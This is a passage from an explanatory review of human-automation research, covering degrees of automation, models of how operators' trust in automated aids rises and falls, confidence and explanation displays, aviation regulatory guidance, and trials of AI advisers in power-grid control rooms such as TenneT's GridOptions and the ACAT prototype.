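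Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the crews did have competing work, because they had to handle new disturbances while monitoring the plant. They had also randomised the order of conditions, and crews still varied widely in whether and when they found the solution. Randomisation stops order from consistently favouring one degree of automation, although chance imbalances can remain among eight crews. Even with randomisation, later failures lack the surprise of the first, when the lumberjack effect should be greatest.

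Endsley's evidence from real operations was a review of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents. Endsley counted 58% as involving operators who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. These cases show that experts can have these problems too, but not that a higher degree of automation made matters worse, because the review contains no comparable flights with less automation and no accidents that automation prevented.

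Part of the disagreement is about how general the lumberjack effect is supposed to be. Endsley treats it as a tendency that depends on competing tasks, displays and training, so a few experiments that don't find it don't refute it. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a general prediction that its supporters must demonstrate in realistic work. Endsley's version fits the mixed results better but is less useful to a designer, who needs to know in advance whether a particular system will show the effect.

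Both sides agree that experiments should include more realistic failures. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 driving studies for the exchange and found only two that used systemic failures. Experiments have therefore rarely examined the kind of failure involved in accidents such as those of the 737 MAX.

### Newer tests

Wickens described air traffic experiments conducted since the meta-analysis by Fitri Trapsilawati, in which 48 people with experience as controllers used an aid that recommended manoeuvres to resolve conflicts. After a period of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have created a conflict with another aircraft. The controllers resolved fewer conflicts on this first failure than when the advice was right, though performance fell much less among those who could see the aircraft's altitudes on a side-view display. This is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead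 people with relevant experience. But as Wickens acknowledged, the experiments did not include a failure of a less automated aid, so they cannot show whether the higher degree of automation caused the drop in performance.

In 2021 Qing and colleagues compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures for nuclear emergencies. Participants using the most automated version performed well and had lower workload, but they also had lower situation awareness, contrary to the result from the Norwegian simulator. Paper and computer procedures differ in display as well as in degree of automation, so the display may partly explain these results.

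Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, had students carry out a simulated nuclear emergency procedure with conventional automation. The automation either acted only when the student told it to, or ran by itself and asked for approval only of critical decisions. Average workload was 22 out of 100 in the first condition and 25 in the second, not a significant difference. When the automation ran by itself, students felt more time pressure but responded faster to a side task, in 10.1 seconds instead of 12.5. So a higher degree of automation can free up some attention without making the work feel easier. The experiment measured workload and trust but not recovery from a failure, so it doesn't show whether more automation makes failures worse.

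### Choosing how much to automate

The meta-analysis gives designers a reason to keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions where they may have to take over manually. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation that brought the benefits without risk, so their results do not support the common advice that a medium degree is best. Designers who reduce automation should expect some loss of routine performance and need to judge whether easier recovery from failures justifies that loss.

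The nuclear experiments give designers a reason not to reject a more automated procedure aid for trained crews just because it ranks higher on a scale of automation. They do not justify assuming that crews will catch the aid's own mistakes. Before relying on that, designers should let crews get accustomed to the aid, then feed the aid false data or make it recommend a wrong step. The test must also measure the same crews' routine performance to show what the extra automation gained.

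Such a test needs far more people than the nuclear experiment had, because each crew has only one first failure and so can test only one version of the aid. Suppose that 10% of crews mishandle a first failure with the less automated aid and 30% with the more automated one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, researchers would need about 62 crews for each version, or 124 in total, which few nuclear operators could spare for one experiment. Designers will often have to combine smaller simulator tests with incident reports and operators' own accounts, and keep a way to reduce the automation if it causes problems in service.

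## How trust forms and whether transparency corrects it

An operator who can overrule automation or switch it off has to decide when to do so, usually without knowing exactly how the system works or when it will fail. Trust partly makes up for that missing knowledge. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a system or person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose.

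### What trust rests on

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that support trust. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how the system works, and purpose is what its designers built it to do. A controller might trust a conflict alert because it has caught real conflicts, because the way it projects aircraft tracks makes sense, or because its makers designed it for that kind of airspace. New users often have only a written description of the system, so their trust may start from purpose and shift towards performance as they gain experience.

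Good calibration also requires operators to distinguish between what a system does well and what it does poorly. At LaGuardia, for example, ASDE-X could track airplanes but not closely spaced fire trucks without transponders. A controller with one overall level of trust in the display would have trusted it too much for trucks or too little for airplanes. Lee and See call the ability to make such distinctions functional specificity. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in the system's capability.

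Trust only partly determines how much operators rely on automation. An operator who trusts an autopilot may have no time to set it up, and one who distrusts it may use it anyway because they are too busy to fly by hand. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found an average correlation of only 0.15 across published studies between people's trust ratings and how much they used or followed automation. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the average means that trust ratings explained about 2% of the differences in use between people. Trust was more strongly related to monitoring. In studies that tracked eye movements, people who trusted automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31, though only a few studies measured this.

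### Trust weighed against self-confidence

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with conventional automation. Two pumps and a heater could each run automatically or by hand. Participants completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training, and rated their trust after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust had been rising slowly, but it fell sharply after each fault and took several trials to recover.

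Trust alone did not account for when operators switched to manual control. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that they used the automatic controllers more when their trust exceeded their confidence in their own manual control. In the version of the model that Lee and Moray published in 1994, the prediction has roughly this form:

use now = a × (previous use) + b × (trust − self-confidence) + individual bias.

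Lee's model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. This is compatible with Patton's 2%, because the two figures measure different things. Lee followed the same operators over many trials and allowed for each person's general preference for manual or automatic control. Patton's figure comes from comparing different people, who may use a rating scale differently. Some of the negative correlations in Patton's review even come from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment. The model's fit is also weaker evidence about trust than it seems, because people tend to carry on as they were, so previous use predicts much of their behaviour.

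Patton's own experiments support comparing trust with self-confidence. In a simulated warehouse, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence, but making the task harder did not affect use. When people had to detect hostile ships, use differed between the easiest and hardest levels, and a further experiment linked use to how demanding people felt the work was.

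Small initial differences in trust can grow because operators often learn about automation only by using it. Suppose two operators both rate their self-confidence at 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their trust at 0.65 and 0.55. The first trusts the automation more than their own ability and switches it on. If each success closes 5% of the gap to full trust, ten successes raise their trust to 0.79. The second works by hand, sees none of those successes and stays at 0.55. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason trust fails to recover fully after a faulty controller improves. The problem is smaller with an aid that displays advice, because operators can compare the advice with events even when they don't follow it.

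### How trust changes with each success and failure

A simple rule shows how successes and failures combine. Let t be trust, from 0 to 1, and r the system's reliability. If each success closes 5% of the gap to full trust and each failure removes 25% of current trust, the average change per task is

0.05r(1 − t) − 0.25(1 − r)t.

Trust settles where this is zero:

t = r / (r + 5(1 − r)).

At 90% reliability, trust settles at about 0.64. A failure then cuts it to 0.48, and it takes eight successes in a row to bring it back above 0.64. At 99% reliability, trust settles at 0.95. These figures are positions on a rating scale, so trust of 0.64 in a system that is right 90% of the time doesn't necessarily mean the operator trusts it too little.

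*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) provides data for checking the rule. Its 75 participants did a picture-recognition task with a simulated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In each of 40 trials, they chose a picture, saw the aid's advice, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and then rated their trust from 0 to 100. Depending on the circumstances, correct advice raised trust by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

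Trust averaged about 70 at the end. At that level, a typical rise of 1.6 points closes about 5% of the gap to full trust, as in the simple rule, but a typical fall of 4.3 points removes only about 6% of current trust. The table compares where trust would settle under each of the two sizes of loss with what participants reported after the last trial.

| Aid's reliability | Predicted trust, 25% loss per failure | Predicted trust, 6% loss per failure | Reported trust |
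|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64 | 88 | 82 |
| 80% | 44 | 77 | 74 |
| 70% | 32 | 66 | 57 |

The 25% loss is clearly too severe for this task. The limits of the trust scale may also help explain the common finding that failures affect trust more than successes. A person whose trust is at 70 out of 100 can lose 70 points but gain only 30. If successes and failures each moved trust 5% of the available distance, a success would add 1.5 points and a failure would remove 3.5. Much of the difference that Yang and colleagues measured could therefore arise even if people gave failures little extra weight.

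The simple rule has another weakness, which is that the hundredth failure does as much damage as the first. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted a model in which experience makes trust more stable. It keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and predicts trust as

t = α / (α + β).

A success adds a fixed amount to α and a failure adds a fixed amount, usually a larger one, to β. If failures count five times as much as successes, trust settles at the same level as under the simple rule, 0.64 at 90% reliability. But for someone who starts with α = 7 and β = 3, a trust of 0.70, a failure on the first task would cut trust to 0.47. After 100 tasks at 90% reliability, another failure would lower it only from 0.65 to 0.63.

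Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with simulated drones that looked for threats. After learning from a person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth one after that, the model had a typical error of 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1. Guo and Yang modified Lee and Moray's older time-series model so that it also predicted trust from the drones' record of successes and failures, and its error was 0.101.

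Some people did not fit the model. Guo and Yang identified one group whose trust swung widely and another whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four participants almost always reported very low trust. A display that estimates an operator's trust from the system's record would give wrong estimates for these people.

The model also assumes that reliability never changes. Suppose the same person completes 1,000 tasks at 90% reliability, and a faulty update then lowers reliability to 50%. After another 100 tasks, predicted trust is 0.56, though it would eventually fall to about 0.17 if reliability stayed at 50%. Real operators might notice the change sooner, but the experiment could not test this because reliability stayed constant for each participant. The speed at which trust falls after such a change matters more for safety than the level it eventually reaches.

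### First failures, easy errors and recovery

The first visible failure often does lasting damage to trust because people may have expected the automation to be perfect. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes this pattern in simulated automated driving. Participants' initial trust varied widely, and those who reported good past experiences with such systems started at an average of 88.6 out of 100. Trust dropped sharply when the automation proved imperfect, then recovered gradually if the automation performed well at the following intersections.

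Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey compared people's first and second experiences of a fault-diagnosis aid failing. Failures affected both trust and complacency more than correct advice did. Losing some trust may therefore be useful if it makes operators check more carefully.

Trust also depends on how difficult the case seems to the operator. In two target-detection experiments, participants whose aid made mistakes on easy cases trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult ones, where they needed its help. They performed worse overall than people whose aid made mistakes only on difficult cases. Software can outperform people at a task they find hard even if it fails at one they find easy, though it is reasonable to suspect an aid that misses something obvious. Judging an aid's ability on hard cases by its mistakes on easy ones is a particular problem with AI, whose strengths often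 differ from those of its users.

Yang and colleagues found that participants' own performance also affected their trust. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a participant's mistake, but by only 1.2 when the participant had already been right. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led participants to change a right answer, and by 3.7 when they kept the right answer. An operator who catches an aid's mistake may therefore learn less from it than one who is misled by it, even though the aid is equally wrong.

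Failures that operators don't notice cannot reduce their trust. If an operator misses half the failures of a 90% reliable system and counts them as successes, the system appears to be 95% reliable. Under the simple rule with a 25% loss, trust then settles at 0.79 instead of 0.64. The operator may respond by monitoring less, and would then miss more failures. Transparency is meant to prevent this by giving operators evidence about the system before they experience its failures.

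### Displays of confidence

An operator deciding whether to follow an aid's advice in a particular case needs to know more than its overall reliability. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display of continually updated information about an aid's confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots saw the display, while the other half knew only the aid's overall reliability.

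Pilots with the live display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Reversing matters because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite recovery actions, so acting on the wrong diagnosis may make the situation worse. The experiment provides some of the best evidence for transparency because the participants were experienced and the benefit appeared in how they flew as well as in their ratings.

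To be useful, such a display must identify cases that the operator is more likely than the aid to get right. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases and an operator working alone is right in 70. With only these overall figures, the operator does best by always following the aid. Now suppose the aid reports high confidence in 60 cases, of which it gets 57 right, and low confidence in the other 40, of which it gets 23 right. If the operator follows the confident advice and decides the other 40 cases alone, getting 28 right, together they get 85 right.

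The benefit disappears if the operator and the aid find the same cases difficult. If the operator gets only 20 of the 40 low-confidence cases right, taking over lowers the total to 77. Taking over can also do harm when the aid's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. If the aid is right 80% of the time at both confidence levels, an operator who takes over the low-confidence cases and gets 70% of them right lowers the total to 76.

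In a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, people predicted others' incomes with help from an AI model. Showing the model's confidence improved trust calibration but was not enough to improve people's decisions, partly because they had little knowledge that could make up for the model's errors. Participants in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* also made poor use of an accurate aid that stated its certainty. Researchers therefore need to test for better calibration and better joint performance separately.

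### Displays of reasoning

Transparency can also mean showing what a system is doing and why. A common model has three levels. The first covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds its predictions and how uncertain they are.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 controlled experiments. The overall trend was towards better situation awareness and performance without higher workload when operators responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task, the kind of system and how far designers had integrated the extra information into the main display. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports a similar benefit with autonomous collision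 avoidance for ships. Transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload.

*Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova et al., 2025) cites two experiments that compared the three levels of transparency and found that adding more information did not necessarily improve results. In another experiment with soldiers, trust rose only among those who saw the system's status and reasoning without its predictions. Situation awareness and workload did not differ significantly between the levels. Extra information can overwhelm operators or make them unsure of what matters.

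Detail may also persuade people without informing them. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. A study that Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues discuss found that people trusted an AI system more if they considered it explainable, whichever method it used to explain itself. These people also performed slightly better, but their trust depended on how clear the explanation seemed, and an explanation can seem clear without describing the system accurately.

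In 2025 Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a large language model's responses. Explanations made participants rely more on the model, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources presumably helped because people could check them, whereas the explanation of a wrong answer comes from the same model that made the mistake.

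Experts can have the same difficulty. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues had 457 hospital clinicians diagnose patients with respiratory failure, sometimes with help from AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used, accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the difference between the two losses was not statistically significant. Clinicians could have seen from the highlighted areas that the model was using irrelevant features, but most did not benefit from them.

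These results do not mean that explanations are generally harmful. Clinicians' accuracy rose slightly with the unbiased model, whether or not it gave explanations. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together compared with the better of the two alone. Either may still help in particular tasks, including the one McGuirl and Sarter studied, but the average result suggests that designers cannot assume a benefit without testing for it.

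Showing people that AI has corrected a mistake may not raise their trust in it either. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned university courses with a simulated human adviser. In some conditions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI assistant visibly helped correct the mistake. The mistake reduced trust in the adviser, but the correction did not raise trust in the AI. This result may not apply to operators, because the participants received advice rather than supervising the AI, and each had only one interaction. It also differs from what Yang and colleagues found when an aid repeatedly corrected people's own mistakes.

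Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues report that developers of aviation assistants asked in a workshop how to instil trust in the system. Lee and See recommend aiming for appropriate trust instead of greater trust. They suggest showing operators how the system's past performance depended on the situation and, in some cases, choosing a simpler algorithm that operators can understand over a more capable one. A good display should sometimes make operators trust the system less, such as when the current situation resembles those in which the system has failed.

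### Advice that matches the controller's own solution

Another way to win acceptance is to make the system solve problems as its operator would. In a study published in 2016, Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested this with 16 air traffic controllers. The controllers first resolved conflicts by hand in a simulator. In a later session they worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Some of its advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and some replayed a colleague's different but workable solution. The researchers disguised the repeated traffic so controllers would not recognise it. Replaying human solutions let the researchers test the effect of matching without building a system that could imitate each controller.

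Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster. Yet they rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. They may have solved the same conflict differently on different days, or judged a solution more harshly because they thought it came from a machine. Lee and See cite an earlier experiment that supports the second explanation, in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. The rejection rate does not show how much each explanation contributed, but controllers would evidently reject some advice even if it matched their own solutions perfectly.

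Controllers may accept advice that matches their own solution, but it doesn't improve their decisions because they would have done the same thing without it. Suppose an adviser suggests something different from the controller's solution in 30 of 100 conflicts. Its suggestion is better in 20 of those cases and worse in 10, and the controller accepts half of each. Ten decisions improve and five get worse. An adviser that always matched the controller would have a higher acceptance rate but would improve no decisions.

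A decision aid that imitates controllers' own solutions could save time, and controllers might become more willing to consider unfamiliar suggestions after seeing many that they agree with. But it would also repeat their mistakes. A controller who overlooks a third aircraft could receive a recommendation that overlooks it too, and take this as independent confirmation. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of a decision aid unless researchers also judge the quality of the solutions. A more useful test would count how often controllers accept advice that is better than their own solution and reject advice that is worse.

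As a compromise, the adviser could match the controller's style when several solutions are equally safe and depart from it only when another solution is clearly better. It could explain each departure, for instance by showing that the controller's usual turn would create a conflict with another aircraft. Controllers would then see explanations mainly when they have a reason to read them.

### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

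The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI applications into three levels. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 the person and the AI work as a team, and at Level 3 the AI makes decisions and acts on them, in some cases without the possibility of a human override. In 2024 EASA published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, which covers Levels 1 and 2. It asks applicants to work out which of the system's outputs need an explanation and to give users explanations that

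- are clear and unambiguous
- help them judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate
- suit their expertise, the task and the situation
- arrive when they need them and have time to use them
- offer more detail on request.

Applicants should also check that the explanations are valid. If the system is operating in unsafe conditions, it should notify the user so that they can act. ASDE-X gave no such notification at LaGuardia when it could not track the vehicles.

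The 2024 document is non-binding guidance, but in November 2025 EASA began consulting on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, a first step towards formal rules. The 2024 guidance considers timing and the user's task, which fits the evidence that extra detail can distract. But the language-model experiment suggests that an explanation can be clear, timely and true to the system's reasoning and still persuade an operator to accept bad advice. Applicants could test for this by giving operators some wrong recommendations, with and without explanations, and counting how many they reject.

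## AI advice in power-grid and railway control rooms

In most experiments on AI advice, people finish one case before starting the next. Grid operators and train dispatchers handle many linked problems at once, each with its own deadline. Some already use automated advisers, but researchers have barely tested how people perform with them.

### An overloaded power line

Electricity spreads over every available path in a grid, so operators cannot simply send it down a line of their choice. A line that carries too much current, which engineers call congestion, heats up, lengthens and sags. If the overload continues, protective equipment disconnects the line, and its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too. To stop one fault from spreading, operators try to follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to be able to lose any single line, transformer or generator without overloading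 the rest.

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe how power-grid operators deal with congestion. Operators use forecasts of weather, demand and generation to see where congestion is likely, then test remedies in simulation software, choosing which ones to test mainly from experience. They can change how lines connect at a substation, ask power plants to produce more or less, use batteries or cut consumption. They put slow remedies in place ahead of time and keep fast ones for emergencies. If an overload alarm still sounds, they have to find a remedy before the line disconnects.

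Every remedy has a last time to decide:

last time to decide = deadline − lead time.

Suppose an alarm sounds at 14:00 and the line will disconnect at 14:20. If switching at a substation takes 5 minutes to arrange, the operator can choose it until 14:15. If a reserve power plant needs 15 minutes, the operator has to choose it by 14:05. An operator who studies the problem for 8 minutes can no longer use the reserve plant in time.

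AI can make the search much shorter. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that produces recommendations in under three seconds, while operators have between a few minutes and several hours to act. But the operator still has to check the advice. Checking four suggestions at four minutes each would take 16 minutes, which is too long for either remedy in the example.

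Operators are also busiest when they most need help. In *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* (2022), Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues measured heart activity, eye movements and self-rated workload among Australian operators who each worked with seven screens. Unexpected events increased workload, partly because operators had to look back and forth between distant screens and search hundreds of text documents for the right procedure. They also had to tell one another what they were doing, because the system did not show it. An AI adviser on another screen could add to this work.

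### Alarm floods

When a line disconnects, voltages and power flows change across the area, and each measurement that crosses a limit can set off its own alarm. The result is an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than operators can read them.

The usual benchmarks for alarm rates come from the process industries, such as refining and chemicals. Guidance from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, and the US standard ISA-18.2 recommend an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, or 144 a day. They treat about twice that rate as the most an operator can manage over long periods. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm flood as starting when more than ten alarms arrive within ten minutes and ending when fewer than five do.

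Many control rooms have far exceeded these rates. Douglas Rothenberg reported in 2009 that the power industry averaged about 2,000 alarms a day, nearly 14 times the benchmark. Before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. These figures come from industrial plants, so they do not show how many alarms a grid operator receives.

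A control room can also meet the daily benchmark of 144 alarms and still have alarm floods. If all 144 came within one hour, operators would get 24 every ten minutes. Designers therefore need to look at the busiest ten minutes as well as the average.

In the false-alarm experiments, people had to decide whether a hazard was real. In an alarm flood, every alarm may be true, but most are triggered by consequences of the same fault, and operators have to work out which one points to the cause. Afzal and colleagues cite a study of nuclear plants in which more than half the alarms were redundant. Software can group alarms by probable cause and hide the rest, but a wrong grouping could conceal a second fault. In another study they cite, operators took longer to diagnose a fault and clear its alarms when they had either too much or too little information.

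### The blackout of August 2003

According to the 2004 final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, a programming error stopped the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, at 14:14 on 14 August 2003. The software, which was conventional rather than AI, gave no sign that it had failed, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was normal.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. None was carrying more than its rated load, and the first was at only 44%, but FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall. Its operators received no alarm for any of these failures. Earlier, at 14:32, a neighbouring utility had phoned to ask about a shared line that had briefly disconnected, and the operators replied that they had seen no alarm for it.

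The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed and restarted one of them at 15:08, but they did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again. The operators seem not to have realised until about 15:42 that the alarms were down. Just after 16:05 another major line disconnected, and within minutes the failures spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, cutting power to about 50 million people. The Task Force thought that operators could probably have prevented the blackout by cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line disconnected.

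Besides the alarm failure, the Task Force blamed FirstEnergy's inadequate tree-cutting and its poor understanding of how vulnerable its grid was. The regional coordinator that should have provided a second check also had a silent failure. An analyst had switched off the automatic running of a program that estimates the state of the grid, fixed a data problem, and forgotten to switch it back on.

FirstEnergy's operators could have looked for the disconnected lines on their displays, but they had no reason to look more often than usual. A signal that showed whether the alarm software was running would have given them one. North American reliability standards now require a monitor that notifies operators when their alarm software fails, and an AI adviser needs the same kind of monitor.

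A grid can collapse too fast for any warning to help. On 28 April 2025, rising voltage led to a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal. According to the Spanish government's report, published that June, operators had responded to earlier power oscillations by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France, which calmed the oscillations but tended to raise the voltage. Many renewable plants were not set to adjust their output to hold voltage down. Once large plants began disconnecting automatically, the grid collapsed in about half a minute. An AI adviser could have helped only in the half hour before that, perhaps by showing operators how each remedy would affect voltage.

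### How GridOptions gives advice

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Its GridOptions tool is one of the first AI-based advisers in a transmission operator's control room. The tool searches for switching changes at substations that would relieve congestion expected over the next day, as Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool*. Switching costs little, but even 20 switches with two positions each can be set in more than a million ways.

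GridOptions uses quality-diversity optimisation, which looks for good solutions that differ from one another instead of a single best one. TenneT calls the tool AI, although this search method does not in itself learn from data. Operators first choose a forecast and see which hours and lines would be congested if they did nothing. They then bring up several strategies, compare how well each relieves the congestion, and open a drawing of the substation to see what they would have to switch. They make the decision and arrange the switching themselves.

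The tool presents evidence for and against each option. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach draws on operators' expertise and makes them less likely to rely on the tool too much or too little. The design is sensible because an operator who must choose between three plans cannot simply press "accept". But if all three plans depend on the same wrong forecast, comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

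Information flows only from GridOptions to the operator. An operator who likes most of a plan cannot, for instance, lock one substation's settings and ask the tool to search again around them. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) propose a two-way version in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*. They listened to operators think aloud during two sessions in TenneT's control room and concluded that the right kind of exchange depends on how much time is left and how uncertain the forecast is.

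| Time frame | What the operator does | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | Limits the search to one region and a few minutes, then picks a plan | Reports the outage and quickly finds remedies |
| Same day | Fixes part of a plan and asks for additions, building up a series of steps | Recalculates, then warns if the plan becomes less effective |
| Day ahead | Compares differing forecasts and looks for a plan that suits several | Tests the strategies for one forecast against another |

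In the day-ahead example, the operator waits before carrying out the plan because the forecast may still change. Real-time operation leaves no time for this kind of exploration, so the operator narrows the problem and the AI returns a few usable answers. This approach could prevent over-intrusive advice during an emergency without leaving the operator passive during quiet periods. However, the study is a design proposal, and Koster and colleagues did not test whether it improves operators' decisions or whether asking for repeated searches takes more time than it saves.

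The AI also has to judge when to interrupt. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal by Antoine Marot and others for an AI agent that runs the grid and warns the operator in advance when it has little confidence in its actions. In a simulation competition based on this idea, each agent had a limited budget of operator attention, and every alarm used some of it. An agent that raised alarms too readily could have none left when it needed help. The budget is a useful way to make developers weigh interrupting the operator against staying silent, but the competition also simulated the operators, so it didn't measure how alarms affect real ones.

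### Trials with operators

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and the other two asked for help more often. Nobody failed a task, and the average score was 90 out of 100. The operators' trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100.

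Only three of the eight also rated workload and usability after carrying out a few broader tasks. Two of these three had been chosen because they had done especially well in the first session. They gave usability an average of 92 out of 100 and workload a score of zero. A workload of zero seems unrealistic for real congestion management, so the tasks were probably much easier than a difficult shift. The operators also worked one at a time, and the study did not compare their work with how they would have solved the same problems without GridOptions.

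Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that GridOptions never gave the operators poor advice. The evaluation therefore shows that operators can navigate the tool, which developers need to know before running harder tests. It does not show whether the tool improves decisions or whether operators would notice a bad plan.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* reports a more demanding test, but with only one participant. The test took place in a replica control room at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The participant had to prevent overloads or voltage problems in a simulated grid, with and without advice from ACAT, a system that uses a neural network to check proposed remedies for further problems. ACAT was an early prototype, at level 3 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness.

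The participant worked through seven scenarios over three days. The table gives the times for the five scenarios where it is clear which condition came first.

| Scenario | Condition tried first | Time without ACAT | Time with ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost line, a few overloads | With ACAT | 417 s | 630 s |
| Lost line, risk of voltage collapse | With ACAT | 605 s | 721 s |
| Lost line, possible blackout | With ACAT | 560 s | 746 s |
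| Lost transformer, voltage collapse | With ACAT | 289 s | 148 s |
| Lost transformer, overloads | Without ACAT | 468 s | 918 s |

The participant was slower with ACAT in four of these five scenarios. In three of the four, however, the ACAT trial came first, so the participant may have been faster without it because the problem was familiar. Familiarity cannot explain the result in the last row, where the participant already knew the scenario and still took almost twice as long with advice, spending some of that time on extra checks. The participant was faster with ACAT in the remaining two scenarios, but solved one of them from memory.

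The solutions were not consistently better with ACAT either. The participant made larger changes to the grid with it in four of the seven scenarios, smaller changes in two, and changes of nearly the same size in one. Heart measurements suggested higher workload with ACAT in several scenarios, but the participant's own workload ratings hardly differed. In five scenarios, average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, about a point lower than trust in the written procedures.

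Some of this distrust was justified. ACAT often recommended cutting off customers, which operators do only as a last resort, and the participant solved every scenario without cutting anyone off. This is a rare example of a grid specialist rejecting doubtful AI advice, though someone who trusted the tool more might have accepted it. ACAT also identified equipment by number, while operators know substations by name, so the participant had to translate each recommendation before using it. Fixing this would be much easier than improving the neural network and might save more time.

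*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a related experiment in a simulated chemical plant, where participants tended to see the AI adviser as extra work. Those who considered its advice more important also trusted it more and reacted faster, but they saw it as a greater burden. These are correlations, so they don't show that the advice made anyone faster.

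More trials may follow from AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic that also supported the GridOptions evaluation and the design study. By September 2025, the project had defined 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios and ways to measure trust and workload, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. The project's report for that period gives no results from trials with operators. Of the two published grid trials described here, one had eight operators and the other had a single participant, far fewer than even the nuclear simulator study, which had eight crews of three. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 survey of AI agents that plan and act by themselves, lists weak human oversight and the lack of standard tests of trust among the gaps common to power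 systems and three other fields.

### From advice to autopilot in Switzerland

Experience at Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, suggests that operators may ignore an advisory tool that takes too long to use. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes an AI tool that recommended when to buy balancing energy, which makes up for differences between electricity generation and consumption. Operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help increase its use. Between January and May 2025, the company then turned the tool into an autopilot that chooses and activates the energy by itself, while operators regularly check the results.

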